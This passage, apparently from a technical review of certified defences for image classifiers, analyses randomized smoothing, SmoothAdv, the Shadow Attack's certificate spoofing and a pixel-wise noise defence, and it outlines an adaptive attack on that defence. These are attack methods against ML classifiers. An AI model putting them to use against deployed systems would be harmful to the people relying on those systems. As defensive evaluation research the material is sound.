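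It is less clear how much of the gain comes from averaging predictions. On CIFAR-10, training with more noisy copies tended to give higher certified accuracy. But the ImageNet classifiers were trained with one copy, which makes averaging predictions the same as averaging losses, so their gains must come from computing the attack on a noisy image. Another comparison on CIFAR-10 supports this. Salman and colleagues ran PGD on the base classifier without noise, then added noise to the attacked images and trained on those. The resulting classifiers had lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv classifiers trained with the same number of steps and a single copy.

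Training on noisy images provides some resistance to attack, even without adversarial examples. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, used the SmoothAdv attack on smoothed classifiers for four image collections, and plain PGD on the same networks without the vote. At low noise levels, the networks without the vote resisted attack about as well as the smoothed classifiers. The two groups faced different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the practical resistance comes from training, though a certificate still requires the vote.

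### What the training does against pre-perturbation attacks

SmoothAdv forces a pre-perturbation attack to use a larger perturbation. Certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so a larger region around the clean image means the attacker must move further from it before a wrong label can have a given radius. SmoothAdv also reduces the harm that the rejection rule does to performance on clean images. At a threshold of 1.0, the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly rises from 22% to 38%.

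A second proof of the radius theorem, which Salman and colleagues give in an appendix, makes the attacker's cost more precise. For any label, let p be the share of noisy copies that receive it. They prove that a change δ to the image can raise or lower σΦ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖. We can apply this to the wrong label that the attacker wants. If a share q of the clean image's noisy copies already receive that label, then the short radius formula can give the attacked image x' a radius of at most

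R(x') ≤ ‖δ‖ + σΦ⁻¹(q)

The second term is negative whenever q is below one half. If σ = 0.5 and 1% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph are classified as "dog", the radius of a "dog" certificate is at most ‖δ‖ − 1.16, even if "cat" wins with only 60% of the votes and so has a small radius itself. If training cuts the share of "dog" to 0.1%, the attacker has to move the photograph another 0.38 to get the same certificate. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label wins will start with the most common wrong label among the noisy copies.

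SmoothAdv does not help the defender recognise an image that somebody has already attacked. It trains the base classifier to give attacked images their original label, and only for changes up to the size limit used in training. The classifier has no output that flags an image as altered.

The classifiers also abstain less. For the best CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 1.0, certification abstained on 5.8% of clean test images, down from 29.5%. This helps accuracy, but it also means that about 94% of the images get a certificate of some size, including some that the classifier labels wrongly.

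### Later certified accuracy

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, compare SmoothAdv with more than a dozen other methods. Their CIFAR-10 figures for SmoothAdv do not all match those in the table above because they come from a version that Salman and colleagues trained with extra data: a shrunken ImageNet and 500,000 unlabelled images. The strongest later method that uses the same noise for every image is one that removes noise from the copies before labelling them. Certified accuracy is again in per cent:

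| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 2.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 63 | 37 | 18 | 56 | 45 | 28 |
| Best later method with the same noise for every image | 66 | 44 | 22 | 59 | 48 | 31 |
| Noise fitted to each image (2025) | 81 | 77 | 68 | 62 | 58 | 50 |

Among methods that use the same noise for every image, progress after SmoothAdv was only three to seven points in these columns, whereas SmoothAdv gained seven to twenty over Cohen and colleagues. Hong and colleagues' own method, in the last row, scores far higher, especially at large radii. But it fits the noise to the clean image, and a defender facing a pre-perturbation attack has only the altered one.

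## The Shadow Attack: large, smooth changes that earn a certificate

The researchers who attacked smoothed classifiers in 2019 looked only for a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, went after the certificate as well. They knew of no earlier work on manipulating certificates, and they called a certificate that an attacker obtains for a wrong label "spoofed". Their method, the Shadow Attack, has three aims:

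- The attacked image looks like the natural original.
- The smoothed classifier gives it a wrong label.
- The certificate for that wrong label has a large radius.

An ordinary evasion attack has only the first two aims. Attackers normally keep a change inconspicuous by limiting its norm, but the third aim, a wrong label with a large radius, requires a change with a large norm. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on the norm with penalties on the features that make a change easy to see.

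In one example, the smoothed classifier certifies a natural photograph of a macaw with a radius of 0.13. It labels the attacked version "bucket" and certifies that label with a radius of 0.24.

### The objective

The attacker picks a wrong label ȳ, draws m noise samples ε₁ to ε_m, and searches for the change δ that minimizes

(1/m) · Σ −log F(x + δ + εᵢ)_ȳ + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ)

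F(·)_ȳ is the probability that the base network gives to the wrong label. The first term is the average loss over the noisy copies, as in the earlier attacks through the noise, except that the attacker now pulls every copy towards one chosen label. The other three terms are penalties, weighted by the λs.

Ghiasi and colleagues average the separate losses of the copies, which makes more sense for an attack that pulls towards a chosen label ȳ than for one that only pushes away from the right label, where it is a poor choice. A copy on which ȳ has a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, and a copy on which it has 90% adds only 0.1, so the copies with a low probability of ȳ count most. That suits an attacker who wants a large radius, because raising the wrong label's share of the vote from 90% to 99% increases the radius from 1.28σ to 2.33σ.

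TV(δ), the total variation, measures how rough the change is. It sums the differences between the change at each pixel and the change at neighbouring pixels, so speckled patterns have a higher total variation than gradual ones. Ghiasi and colleagues square this sum.

A uniform shift in brightness or colour has zero total variation, however large it is. C(δ) penalizes such shifts by averaging the absolute change in each of the red, green and blue channels and summing the squares of the three averages. Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as a limit on the change in each channel's mean, but the formula is stricter. Because it uses absolute values, it also penalizes brightening half the image and darkening the other half equally, which leaves the mean unchanged.

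Dissim(δ) penalizes differences between the changes to the three colour channels. Ghiasi and colleagues compute it from the squared differences between each pair of channel changes. If red, green and blue all change by the same amount, the pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps roughly the same colour balance. The 3-channel version of the attack lets the changes differ and uses this penalty with λ_s = 0.5. The 1-channel version adds a single grey pattern to all three channels, so the penalty is always zero and there are a third as many numbers to optimize, 1,024 instead of 3,072 on a CIFAR-10 image.

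The attacker doesn't care which wrong label wins. They run the whole search once for each candidate label and keep the best result.

### Why a long change can look faint

The l2 norm ignores where in the image the changes are. Here are three changes to an ImageNet photograph, with brightness measured in steps out of 255:

| Change | l2 norm | Average difference between neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
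| Every pixel 8 steps darker | 12.2 | 0 |
| A gradual ramp from 14 steps darker at the left edge to 14 steps brighter at the right | 12.4 | 0.06 steps |
| Every pixel 8 steps brighter or darker at random | 12.2 | 8 steps |

The three changes are almost equally long. But the ramp looks like slightly uneven lighting, while the random pattern covers the photograph in grain and has more than a hundred times the ramp's total variation.

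The penalties for smooth changes are very small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and λ_c = 1.0, the setting Ghiasi and colleagues used for smoothed classifiers, darkening the whole image by 8 steps adds a penalty of about 0.003, while raising the wrong label's probability from 1% to 90% on every copy lowers the loss by 4.5. Because C(δ) uses averages, the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the image. The same darkening gets the same penalty on ImageNet, where its l2 norm is 12.2, as on CIFAR-10, where its l2 norm is only 1.7.

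A uniform darkening alone would seldom change the label, so the attack has to find a smooth pattern that the network is sensitive to. Randomized smoothing may make this easier. Independent noise in every pixel hides fine detail, so a base classifier trained on noisy images probably relies more on coarse shapes and shading, which a smooth change alters. Ghiasi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

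They also don't report how long their changes were, but Vo, Haq and colleagues reran the attack on ImageNet in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026) and give two examples. The changes had l2 norms of 13.28 and 12.94, equivalent to shifting every colour value by about nine on the 0–255 scale. The clean images had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58, and the attacked ones 1.14 and 1.23. Since certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, each change had to be at least as long as the two radii combined, which is 1.54 for the first image and 1.81 for the second. The attack's changes were seven to nine times that length, far larger than a spoofed certificate requires.

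### Results against smoothed classifiers

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, using 400 noisy copies of each image and 300 optimization steps. If every step uses all 400 copies, the attack takes 120,000 gradient computations for each candidate label. The strongest attack that Salman and colleagues describe takes 2,560 for a whole image. Trying all 999 wrong labels on ImageNet required too much computation, so Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten, classes 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000.

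On images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the 3-channel attack always found an adversarial example and the 1-channel attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. These figures don't include any minimum radius. Vo and colleagues also interpret the success rate as the share of images not certified with their original label, which would count an abstention as a success. The radii are better evidence of spoofing. The table gives their averages and standard deviations:

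| Images | σ | Average, natural images | Average, attacked images | Standard deviation, natural images | Standard deviation, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.234 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.442 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
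| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.519 | 0.322 |

Attacked images get larger radii on average than natural ones on CIFAR-10 at every σ, but on ImageNet only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is 0.01. Ghiasi and colleagues claim this for the various networks and noise levels, which is too broad. According to Vo and colleagues, the ImageNet experiments used 50 images. With so few images and a standard deviation of 0.109, a difference of 0.01 is indistinguishable from a tie. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, the attacked images' radii are nearly 40% smaller than those of natural images, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

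The ImageNet figures probably understate what the attack can do. An attacker with more computing power could try every wrong label, and a label that resembles the true class would often be easier to reach than any of ten fixed labels. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap this would close.

If the radii follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads in the table, rejecting small radii would work much better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would accept about 45% of natural images and 86% of attacked ones, which is worse than having no threshold. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, a threshold of 1.0 would accept about 53% of natural images and 13% of attacked ones, so it would stop most attacks but also reject nearly half of the natural images.

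All of these radii are smaller than the usual certification procedure would give. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues imply an average radius above 1.1 for correctly labelled images, while the average for natural images here is 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues don't state how many noisy copies they used to compute the certificates, but a number far below 100,000 would explain the difference. It would also explain the spread of only 0.005 at σ = 0.12. With about 200 copies, the sampling ceiling at that noise level is 0.22, and unanimous votes would give nearly every attacked image exactly that radius. More copies would increase both the natural and the spoofed radii, but we can't tell from the table which would grow more, so the attack's lead on CIFAR-10 might shrink or disappear under the standard settings. The attack would still produce substantial spoofed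 certificates, since more sampling tends to make them larger.

### Against SmoothAdv

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that Salman and colleagues had trained with SmoothAdv. For this attack, they used 40% of the images from the main experiment. At σ = 0.5, natural images had an average radius of 0.60, up from 0.47 without SmoothAdv. Attacked images had an average radius of 0.65 both with and without SmoothAdv.

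SmoothAdv forces attackers to make larger changes to an image, which hinders those with a fixed limit on the size of the change. The Shadow Attack has no such limit, so its images may have looked worse. Ghiasi and colleagues report only the radii, so we can't tell from their test whether SmoothAdv makes the attack easier to see.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Ghiasi and colleagues varied the attack's settings on ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, to see what each part contributes. They used a lighter version of the attack, with 50 noisy copies, 30 steps and λ_c = 20. The search converged within ten steps, so the 300 steps in the main experiments were a precaution. On small images, the attack can work with much less computation than the main experiments used.

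They also varied the weight on colour differences from 0 to 5 and the weight on total variation from 0 to 0.3, and printed the resulting images side by side. The images show how the penalties affect the look of the change, but ten small pictures are weak evidence of how easily people would notice it.

On 100 random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, the 1-channel attack, which is restricted to grey patterns, produced certified radii almost as large as those from the 3-channel attack. A defender therefore can't expect spoofed images to have strange colours.

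### A certificate that uses no noise

The non-overlap argument applies to any kind of certificate, so spoofing should also work against defences that don't add noise. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this on CROWN-IBP, a method for training networks whose predictions can be certified against l-infinity changes.

These certificates come from interval bound propagation. The defender chooses a limit ε, such as 2/255, and replaces each pixel value with the interval of values it could take within that limit. Each layer of the network then turns intervals into new intervals that are guaranteed to contain every possible result. If the final intervals show that no other label can score higher than the predicted one, the defender issues a certificate. The method uses no sampling, and its bounds always hold. It gives a yes or no answer for the chosen ε instead of a radius.

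*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, includes a CIFAR-10 network that mislabels 26% of clean images. PGD raised the error to 40% at the smaller perturbation limit, and the certificates guarantee that no attack within that limit can raise it above 51%. The Shadow Attack does not contradict this guarantee, because its perturbations can exceed that limit.

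For this experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues replaced the loss over noisy copies with the loss used to train CROWN-IBP, which rewards intervals tight enough to rule out a change of label. The attacker computes this loss for a wrong label instead of the right one used in training. They used only the 1-channel attack and replaced C(δ) with the l2 norm of the perturbation.

They attacked nine small and eight large network designs, each trained once for a limit of 2/255 and once for 8/255. They report error rates, and subtracting these from 100% gives the average shares of certified images:

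| Limit | Networks | Natural images certified with the right label | Attacked images certified with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

In every row, attacked images got certificates for a wrong label more often than natural images got them for the right label. For the limit of 2/255, the paper's text gives a much lower figure, with roughly 15% of attacked images certified. That doesn't fit the paper's error rates, which average 54% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones.

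Ghiasi and colleagues also tried the attack with an ordinary classification loss, which seeks a wrong label and ignores the certificate. This raised error rates by about 50%. At a limit of 2/255, this means only about a fifth to a quarter of attacked images received a wrong-label certificate, and at 8/255 almost none did. Targeting the certificate therefore makes a large difference, and tests that count only wrong labels can badly underestimate or overestimate the threat of spoofing.

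At 8/255 the attacked images may look less natural. If a clean image is certified for the right label at that limit, any attacked version certified for a wrong label must differ from it by more than 16 brightness steps in at least one colour value. A smooth pattern of that strength could be visible on a plain background. Most natural images have no certificate at this limit, and attacking them can require much smaller changes.

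### Whether the attack breaks the defence

Despite their paper's title, Ghiasi and colleagues write that the guarantee for an attacked image remains correct, and that the attacker is "hiding behind a certificate". They present the attack as a warning against treating certificates as evidence that a label is right. In their conclusion, they go a little further and call certificates unreliable indicators of "robustness or accuracy". The experiments support this claim for accuracy. Whether they support it for robustness depends on what the word means, since the attacked image's label is stable within the certified distance.

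The defence promised protection only against changes up to a certain length, and the attack's changes are larger. A revised version of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) accepts that the attacked images are technically outside the adversarial model, but still counts the attack as a successful bypass because people can't distinguish them from the originals.

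Whether the Shadow Attack matters depends on why the defender limited the length of changes. If something about the system prevents longer changes, the attack is irrelevant. But researchers usually use the l2 norm to approximate what a person would notice, and an attacker who controls the image file can make a longer change. The relevant limit for that attacker is visibility, and a smooth change of length 13 may be harder to see than a much shorter speckled one.

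This argument depends on the attacked images looking natural, which is the least tested of the three aims. Ghiasi and colleagues support it with example pictures but no trial with human viewers. Vo and colleagues add that the penalties force the search to trade the attack's strength against the image's appearance, which can make it hard to find short changes that still earn a certificate. They later built a smaller attack that strictly limits the length of the change and alters only selected regions of the image.

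## The 2022 pre-perturbation test and the defence by pixel-wise noise

Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, called an attack that alters an image before the defender certifies it "pre-perturbation". They warned that the smoothed classifier could then give the same wrong label throughout the certified region (consistent misclassification), so that the certificate would help the attacker. The Shadow Attack had demonstrated this problem two years earlier, but Hong and Hong presented it as one that earlier papers on smoothing had not discussed, and they cited neither the Shadow Attack paper nor SmoothAdv. They contributed a defence and a comparison of certified accuracy before and after an attack.

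### The noise generator

Standard smoothing adds noise with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Hong and Hong let both vary, so that pixel value i gets noise with its own mean μᵢ and its own standard deviation σᵢ. This makes the noise anisotropic. A small network, the noise generator, chooses these numbers for each image. Certification then works like this:

1. Run the noise generator on the incoming image. It returns a mean map, which holds all the μᵢ, and a variance map, which holds all the σᵢ.
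2. Make noisy copies of the image. Each pixel value becomes xᵢ + μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Run the base classifier on the copies, count the votes and compute the lower confidence bound on pA, as in standard smoothing.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the winning label with a radius that depends on the smallest σᵢ. Otherwise abstain.

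The generator has four convolutional layers and splits into two branches, one for each map. A sigmoid function limits the values in both maps, because extreme values could stop the training from converging. The generator runs only once per image, so it adds little time. Certifying an ImageNet image took 27.43 seconds on four graphics cards, compared with 27.09 seconds for standard smoothing.

Hong and Hong train the generator and the base classifier together by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses:

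- The smoothing loss is −log of the probability that the base classifier gives to the right label on noisy copies, with five noise samples per training image. It rewards maps that make the copies easy to classify.
- The variance loss is |min σᵢ − σ₀| / σ₀, where σ₀ is a target that the defender picks. It keeps the smallest standard deviation close to the target. Without it, the generator could make the copies easy to classify by removing the noise, and the certified radius would shrink towards zero.
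- The mean loss is the l2 norm of the mean map. It discourages shifts so large that they distort the image.

The variance loss depends only on the smallest σᵢ, so the generator can put more noise in other pixels without affecting this loss. All three losses use clean training images, so Hong and Hong's generator is not trained on attacked images, whereas SmoothAdv attacks each image during training.

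### The certified radius

Suppose the two maps stay fixed. If we divide every pixel value by its σᵢ, the noise becomes ordinary isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the radius theorem applies. The label therefore stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(pA)

Hong and Hong prove this directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and acknowledge that another group had already reached the same result. The inequality describes an ellipsoid, which extends further in the directions of the noisier pixels. To get a certified radius in the l2 norm, they take the largest ball that fits inside it:

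R = min σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

For example, if an image has only two pixel values, with σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 2.0, and pA is 0.9, the certified region reaches 0.64 from the image in the first direction and 2.56 in the second. The certified radius is 0.64.

The mean map does not appear in the formula, because it shifts the noisy copies of x and of x + δ by the same amount. It can still increase the radius by increasing pA. If the smallest σᵢ is 1.0 and a well-chosen shift raises pA from 0.7 to 0.9, the radius grows from 0.52 to 1.28.

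On clean images, with the best noise level for each radius, Hong and Hong report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 55% and 22%. Hong and Hong's figures hold only if the certificate stays valid when the maps depend on the image, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that earlier methods of this type lacked formal guarantees.

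### Why the defence might resist an altered image

Hong and Hong expect protection because the mean map should move an altered image back towards its correct class, and the larger noise in some pixels should mask the attacker's change.

The claim about the mean map is plausible for an image that is still on the right side of the boundary. But the generator doesn't receive the label, so it has to infer from the pixels which way to shift the image, and it was trained to do this on clean images. If an attacker has already moved a cat photograph into the dog region, the mean map may well push it further in.

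In the linear example with σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.7 left the photograph 0.1 inside "dog", with a certified radius of 0.1. Now suppose that a mean map moves every image 0.5 deeper into whichever region it is in. The clean photograph's radius rises from 0.6 to 1.1, as intended, but the attacked photograph's radius also rises, from 0.1 to 0.6. A cautious defender would have disregarded the wrong label's certificate at a radius of 0.1, but might trust it at 0.6. A trained mean map is less crude and might undo part of the attacker's pattern, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so more often than it makes things worse.

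A mean map that was the same for every image would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help. In their study of random pre-processing, Gao and colleagues analyse a toy problem in which each input is a single number and the two classes are bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The defender adds noise with a mean of 1 to every input. Once the classifier has learned to allow for the shift and takes a majority vote, it behaves exactly like the undefended classifier. For example, both keep 82% of their correct answers against changes of up to 0.5. So the mean map has to depend on the image to be useful, which means an attacker who controls the image can influence the map.

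The noise does not drown out the attacker's change, even though its total length is much greater. At σ = 1.0, the noise added to an ImageNet image has an l2 length of about 388, while a shift of 16 brightness steps in every pixel value has a length of 24. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and its standard deviation along the direction of the shift is only 1.0. The shift therefore moves the cloud of noisy copies by 24 standard deviations.

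Extra noise helps in the pixels that the attacker alters, because the certified region depends on δᵢ/σᵢ. At worst, a change of length 0.5 can cut the winner's share from 90% to 61% if σᵢ is 0.5 in the altered pixels, but only to 78% if σᵢ is 1.0. But an attacker who knows the variance map can concentrate the change in the pixels with the least noise. The worst-case guarantee is then the same as for isotropic noise at the smallest σᵢ.

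The generator also probably added little extra noise anywhere in the pre-perturbation test. The target σ₀ was 1.0, and a plain sigmoid returns values between 0 and 1. Hong and Hong certified 24% of the clean images at a radius of 3.5. The sampling ceiling is about 3.8 times the smallest σᵢ, so for those images the smallest σᵢ must have been at least 0.92. Unless the network rescales its sigmoid output, their σᵢ all lay between 0.92 and 1, and the noise was almost isotropic. Any protection would then have come from the mean map. In their 2025 follow-up, Hong and colleagues cap the corresponding values at 1 and observe that the generator produces large mean shifts to compensate for the strong noise.

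### The test

Hong and Hong attacked each image with ten steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. They then certified the attacked images and compared their certified accuracy with that of the clean images. They did this for their own method with σ₀ = 1.0 and for the standard method of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 1.0.

They don't name the image collection, but it must be ImageNet. The clean figures for the standard method are those of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, and from a radius of 1.0 upwards the clean figures for the new method match Hong and Hong's own ImageNet results. Those results come from 500 images. Certified accuracy is in per cent, and the loss is relative to the clean figure:

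| Radius | Isotropic, clean | Isotropic, attacked | Relative loss | Pixel-wise, clean | Pixel-wise, attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 30 | 31% | 57 | 40 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 24 | 37% | 54 | 33 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 33 | 19 | 42% | 49 | 30 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 26 | 14 | 46% | 44 | 27 | 39% |
| 2.0 | 19 | 10 | 47% | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 7 | 53% | 34 | 20 | 41% |
| 3.0 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 30 | 17 | 43% |
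| 3.5 | 9 | 5 | 44% | 24 | 14 | 42% |

Hong and Hong conclude that their method is more robust because its relative loss is smaller in almost every row. But it loses more percentage points than the standard method at every radius: 17 against 14 at radius 0, 21 against 14 at 0.5, and 10 against 4 at 3.5. Neither measure is obviously right, since a method that starts higher can lose more points.

Up to a radius of 1.0, the relative losses are nearly equal. The pixel-wise method ends higher in this range because it started higher, and there is little sign that it counters the attack. At larger radii its relative loss is smaller, and the gap is largest at 2.5, where it reaches 12 points. Part of that gap could be chance, as the isotropic figures of 15% and 7% correspond to only about 75 and 35 images. The clean radii probably explain another part. Of the clean images that the pixel-wise method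 certifies at 2.5, 71% also pass at 3.5, compared with 60% for the isotropic method. An attack that shortens every radius by the same amount therefore pushes a smaller share of the pixel-wise method's images below 2.5.

After the attack, the pixel-wise method still has higher certified accuracy than the standard method, by 9 to 13 points, so a defender who expected exactly this attack would have good reason to choose it. It is less clear whether the pixel-wise method is a better choice than SmoothAdv, a training method that was designed to resist attack and was already three years old, because Hong and Hong didn't test a classifier trained with SmoothAdv.

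### Missing counts of wrong certificates

Certified accuracy counts the images that get the right label with a large enough radius. After an attack, an image can drop out of this count because the classifier certifies a wrong label, abstains, or gives the right label with too small a radius. Hong and Hong set out to study certified wrong labels, but their table doesn't separate these from the other two outcomes.

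At radius 0, the isotropic classifier failed to certify the right label for 70% of the attacked images, and the pixel-wise classifier failed for 60%. Each failure could be either an abstention or a spoofed certificate for a wrong label. The isotropic classifier could therefore have issued spoofed certificates for anywhere from 0% to 70% of the images, and the pixel-wise classifier for anywhere from 0% to 60%, so we can't tell which issued more.

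Counting the certificates for wrong labels would have taken no extra computation, because the certification procedure already returns a label and a radius for each attacked image. For every radius R, one could report the share of images with the right label and a radius of at least R, the share with a wrong label and a radius of at least R, and the remaining share. The clean images need the same breakdown, since smoothed classifiers also certify wrong labels for some images that haven't been attacked.

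### The size of the change

At σ = 1.0, the isotropic classifier can certify an l2 radius of at most about 3.8, but an l-infinity limit of 16/255 allows an l2 change of up to about 24 on an ImageNet image. The clean images' certificates therefore don't cover changes of this size, so the loss of accuracy doesn't contradict them.

The rule that certified regions with different labels cannot overlap doesn't restrict the attacker much here either. For the isotropic classifier, even with both radii at the ceiling, it requires a change with an l2 norm of only 7.6. Hong and Hong would have had to repeat the attack with l2 limits of, say, 2, 4 and 8 to find out how large the change has to be in practice.

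The isotropic classifier kept 30 of its 44 points, which is surprising given so generous a limit. The Shadow Attack nearly always succeeded against such classifiers, in two known cases with changes of only about 13. The comparison is rough, because that attack had no limit on individual pixels and used far more computation, but it suggests that ten steps of PGD were far from finding the worst case.

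Hong and Hong call their PGD a strong white-box attack. They don't state its step size, whether it averaged its gradient over noisy copies, or whether it took the noise generator into account. If it ignored the noise, it targeted only the base classifier. If it added noise but drew only one noisy copy per step, ten steps were probably too few, judging by the much longer runs of Gao and colleagues.

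Leaving the generator out of the PGD attack would have biased the comparison in favour of the pixel-wise method. That method centres its noisy copies on x' + μ(x'), where x' is the attacked image and μ(x') is its mean map. Without the generator, PGD would have attacked the base classifier around x', which is where the isotropic method centres its copies. The pixel-wise method could then have done better after the attack partly because PGD targeted the wrong point, which an attacker could correct.

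### An attack designed for this defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of how it works. It says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack. Running an existing attack, even the best one, is a poor substitute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers have adapted existing attacks to existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly against a new one. When PGD fails, there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the defence may only have made the gradient uninformative.

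Past evaluations suggest that even a serious attempt to break a defence can miss an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what to change for their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend, as one of their main lessons, attacking the whole defence at once, including any step that processes the input before classification, which here includes the noise generator.

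The closest relatives of Hong and Hong's method appear in a study by Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They re-examined nine defences that adjust either the image or the network for each input. Seven of these relied on an additional network. All nine had reported more robustness than they had, in some cases far more:

- One defence had a reported accuracy of 65% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 13%.
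- Another fell from 79.2% to 66.6%, exactly the accuracy of the underlying network without the defence.
- A third had done well against images that an attack program had prepared for the underlying network. However, the program returned the clean image whenever its attack failed, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues pushed every image as far as they could, accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without the defence.

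None of these nine defences issued certificates, so the numbers don't carry over to Hong and Hong's method. But they show how much can depend on attack details that a short description leaves out. Croce and colleagues also assume that a white-box attacker knows the parameters of any additional network, so by their standard a white-box test of the pixel-wise method has to include the noise generator.

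This should be easier than it was for the nine defences. All of those ran an iterative procedure on each input, which can make gradients hard to compute or use. The noise generator is a short network made of ordinary layers, so the attacker can compute gradients through it directly. For a chosen wrong label c, each step of the attack would go like this:

1. Run the generator on the current attacked image x' to get μ(x') and σ(x').
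2. Draw m samples z of standard noise and form the copies x' + μ(x') + σ(x')·z, multiplying pixel by pixel.
3. Compute the average loss of the copies for label c.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to x', including the effect of x' on both maps, then take a step and project the result back into the permitted region.

The 2019 attacks on smoothed classifiers already contain most of this. The new step is to account for how the maps respond. Suppose that, with the maps fixed, a small movement of the image in direction A raises the wrong label's score by 5 per unit, and one in direction B raises it by 2. The mean map, however, cancels 90% of any movement in direction A and none in direction B. An attack that treats the maps as fixed then moves mostly in direction A and gains about 1.2 per unit of change, while an attack that includes the generator moves mostly in direction B and gains about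 2.1.

An attacker who wants a certificate also has something new to aim for. With isotropic noise, the radius for a wrong label is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is that label's share of the noisy copies, and the attacker can only increase p. With the generator it is

R(x') = min σᵢ(x') · Φ⁻¹(p)

and the generator computes the σᵢ from the attacked image. The attacker can therefore add a term to the loss that rewards a larger smallest σᵢ. If that raised the minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 without changing the vote, the radius would grow by half. A network that caps σᵢ at 1 would block most of this, but an attack should at least try it.

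Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to use a consistent loss, one whose higher values always correspond to a stronger attack. The usual PGD loss is not consistent here, because it can rise when the classifier merely abstains. The attacker wants a certified radius for one chosen wrong label, so the loss should track that radius.

The isotropic classifier should face the same attack without the generator, using the same number of steps and noisy copies. Testing the defence with only the mean map and with only the variance map would also be useful, since Hong and Hong's two reasons for expecting protection are separate claims. An attack that uses only the returned labels would help check the gradients. Croce and colleagues successfully used a similar attack against the defence that had reported 79.2%. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests running many attacks and keeping the most successful one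 for each image, which here is the one that produces the largest certified radius for a wrong label.

Hong and colleagues kept the noise generator in their 2025 follow-up but did not repeat the pre-perturbation test. The scripts listed in the paper's code repository, youbin2014's *UCAN*, are for training and certification, not attacks.

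## Whether noise fitted to an attacked input can be certified

The radius theorem assumes that an image x and a changed image x + δ receive the same noise. A noise generator whose output depends on its input breaks this assumption, because it computes a different pair of maps for each image. The radius formula of Hong and Hong is correct for fixed maps, but it can fail if the defender reruns the generator on every incoming image.

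### A claimed radius that fails

In the linear example with σ = 0.5, a mean map moves every image 0.5 deeper into whichever region it is in. The noisy copies of the clean cat photograph are then centred 1.1 inside "cat", which gives the photograph a claimed radius of 1.1. If the photograph is moved 0.7 towards "dog", well within that radius, its copies are centred 0.6 inside "dog" and about 88% of them get that label, so the claimed radius is false. If the defender had applied the clean photograph's shift to the altered one, the copies would have been centred 0.4 inside "cat", and 79% would have been labelled "cat".

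The change of 0.7 moved the centre of the copies by 1.7, because the mean map reversed direction. In general, if the noise level stays the same, the label is safe as long as

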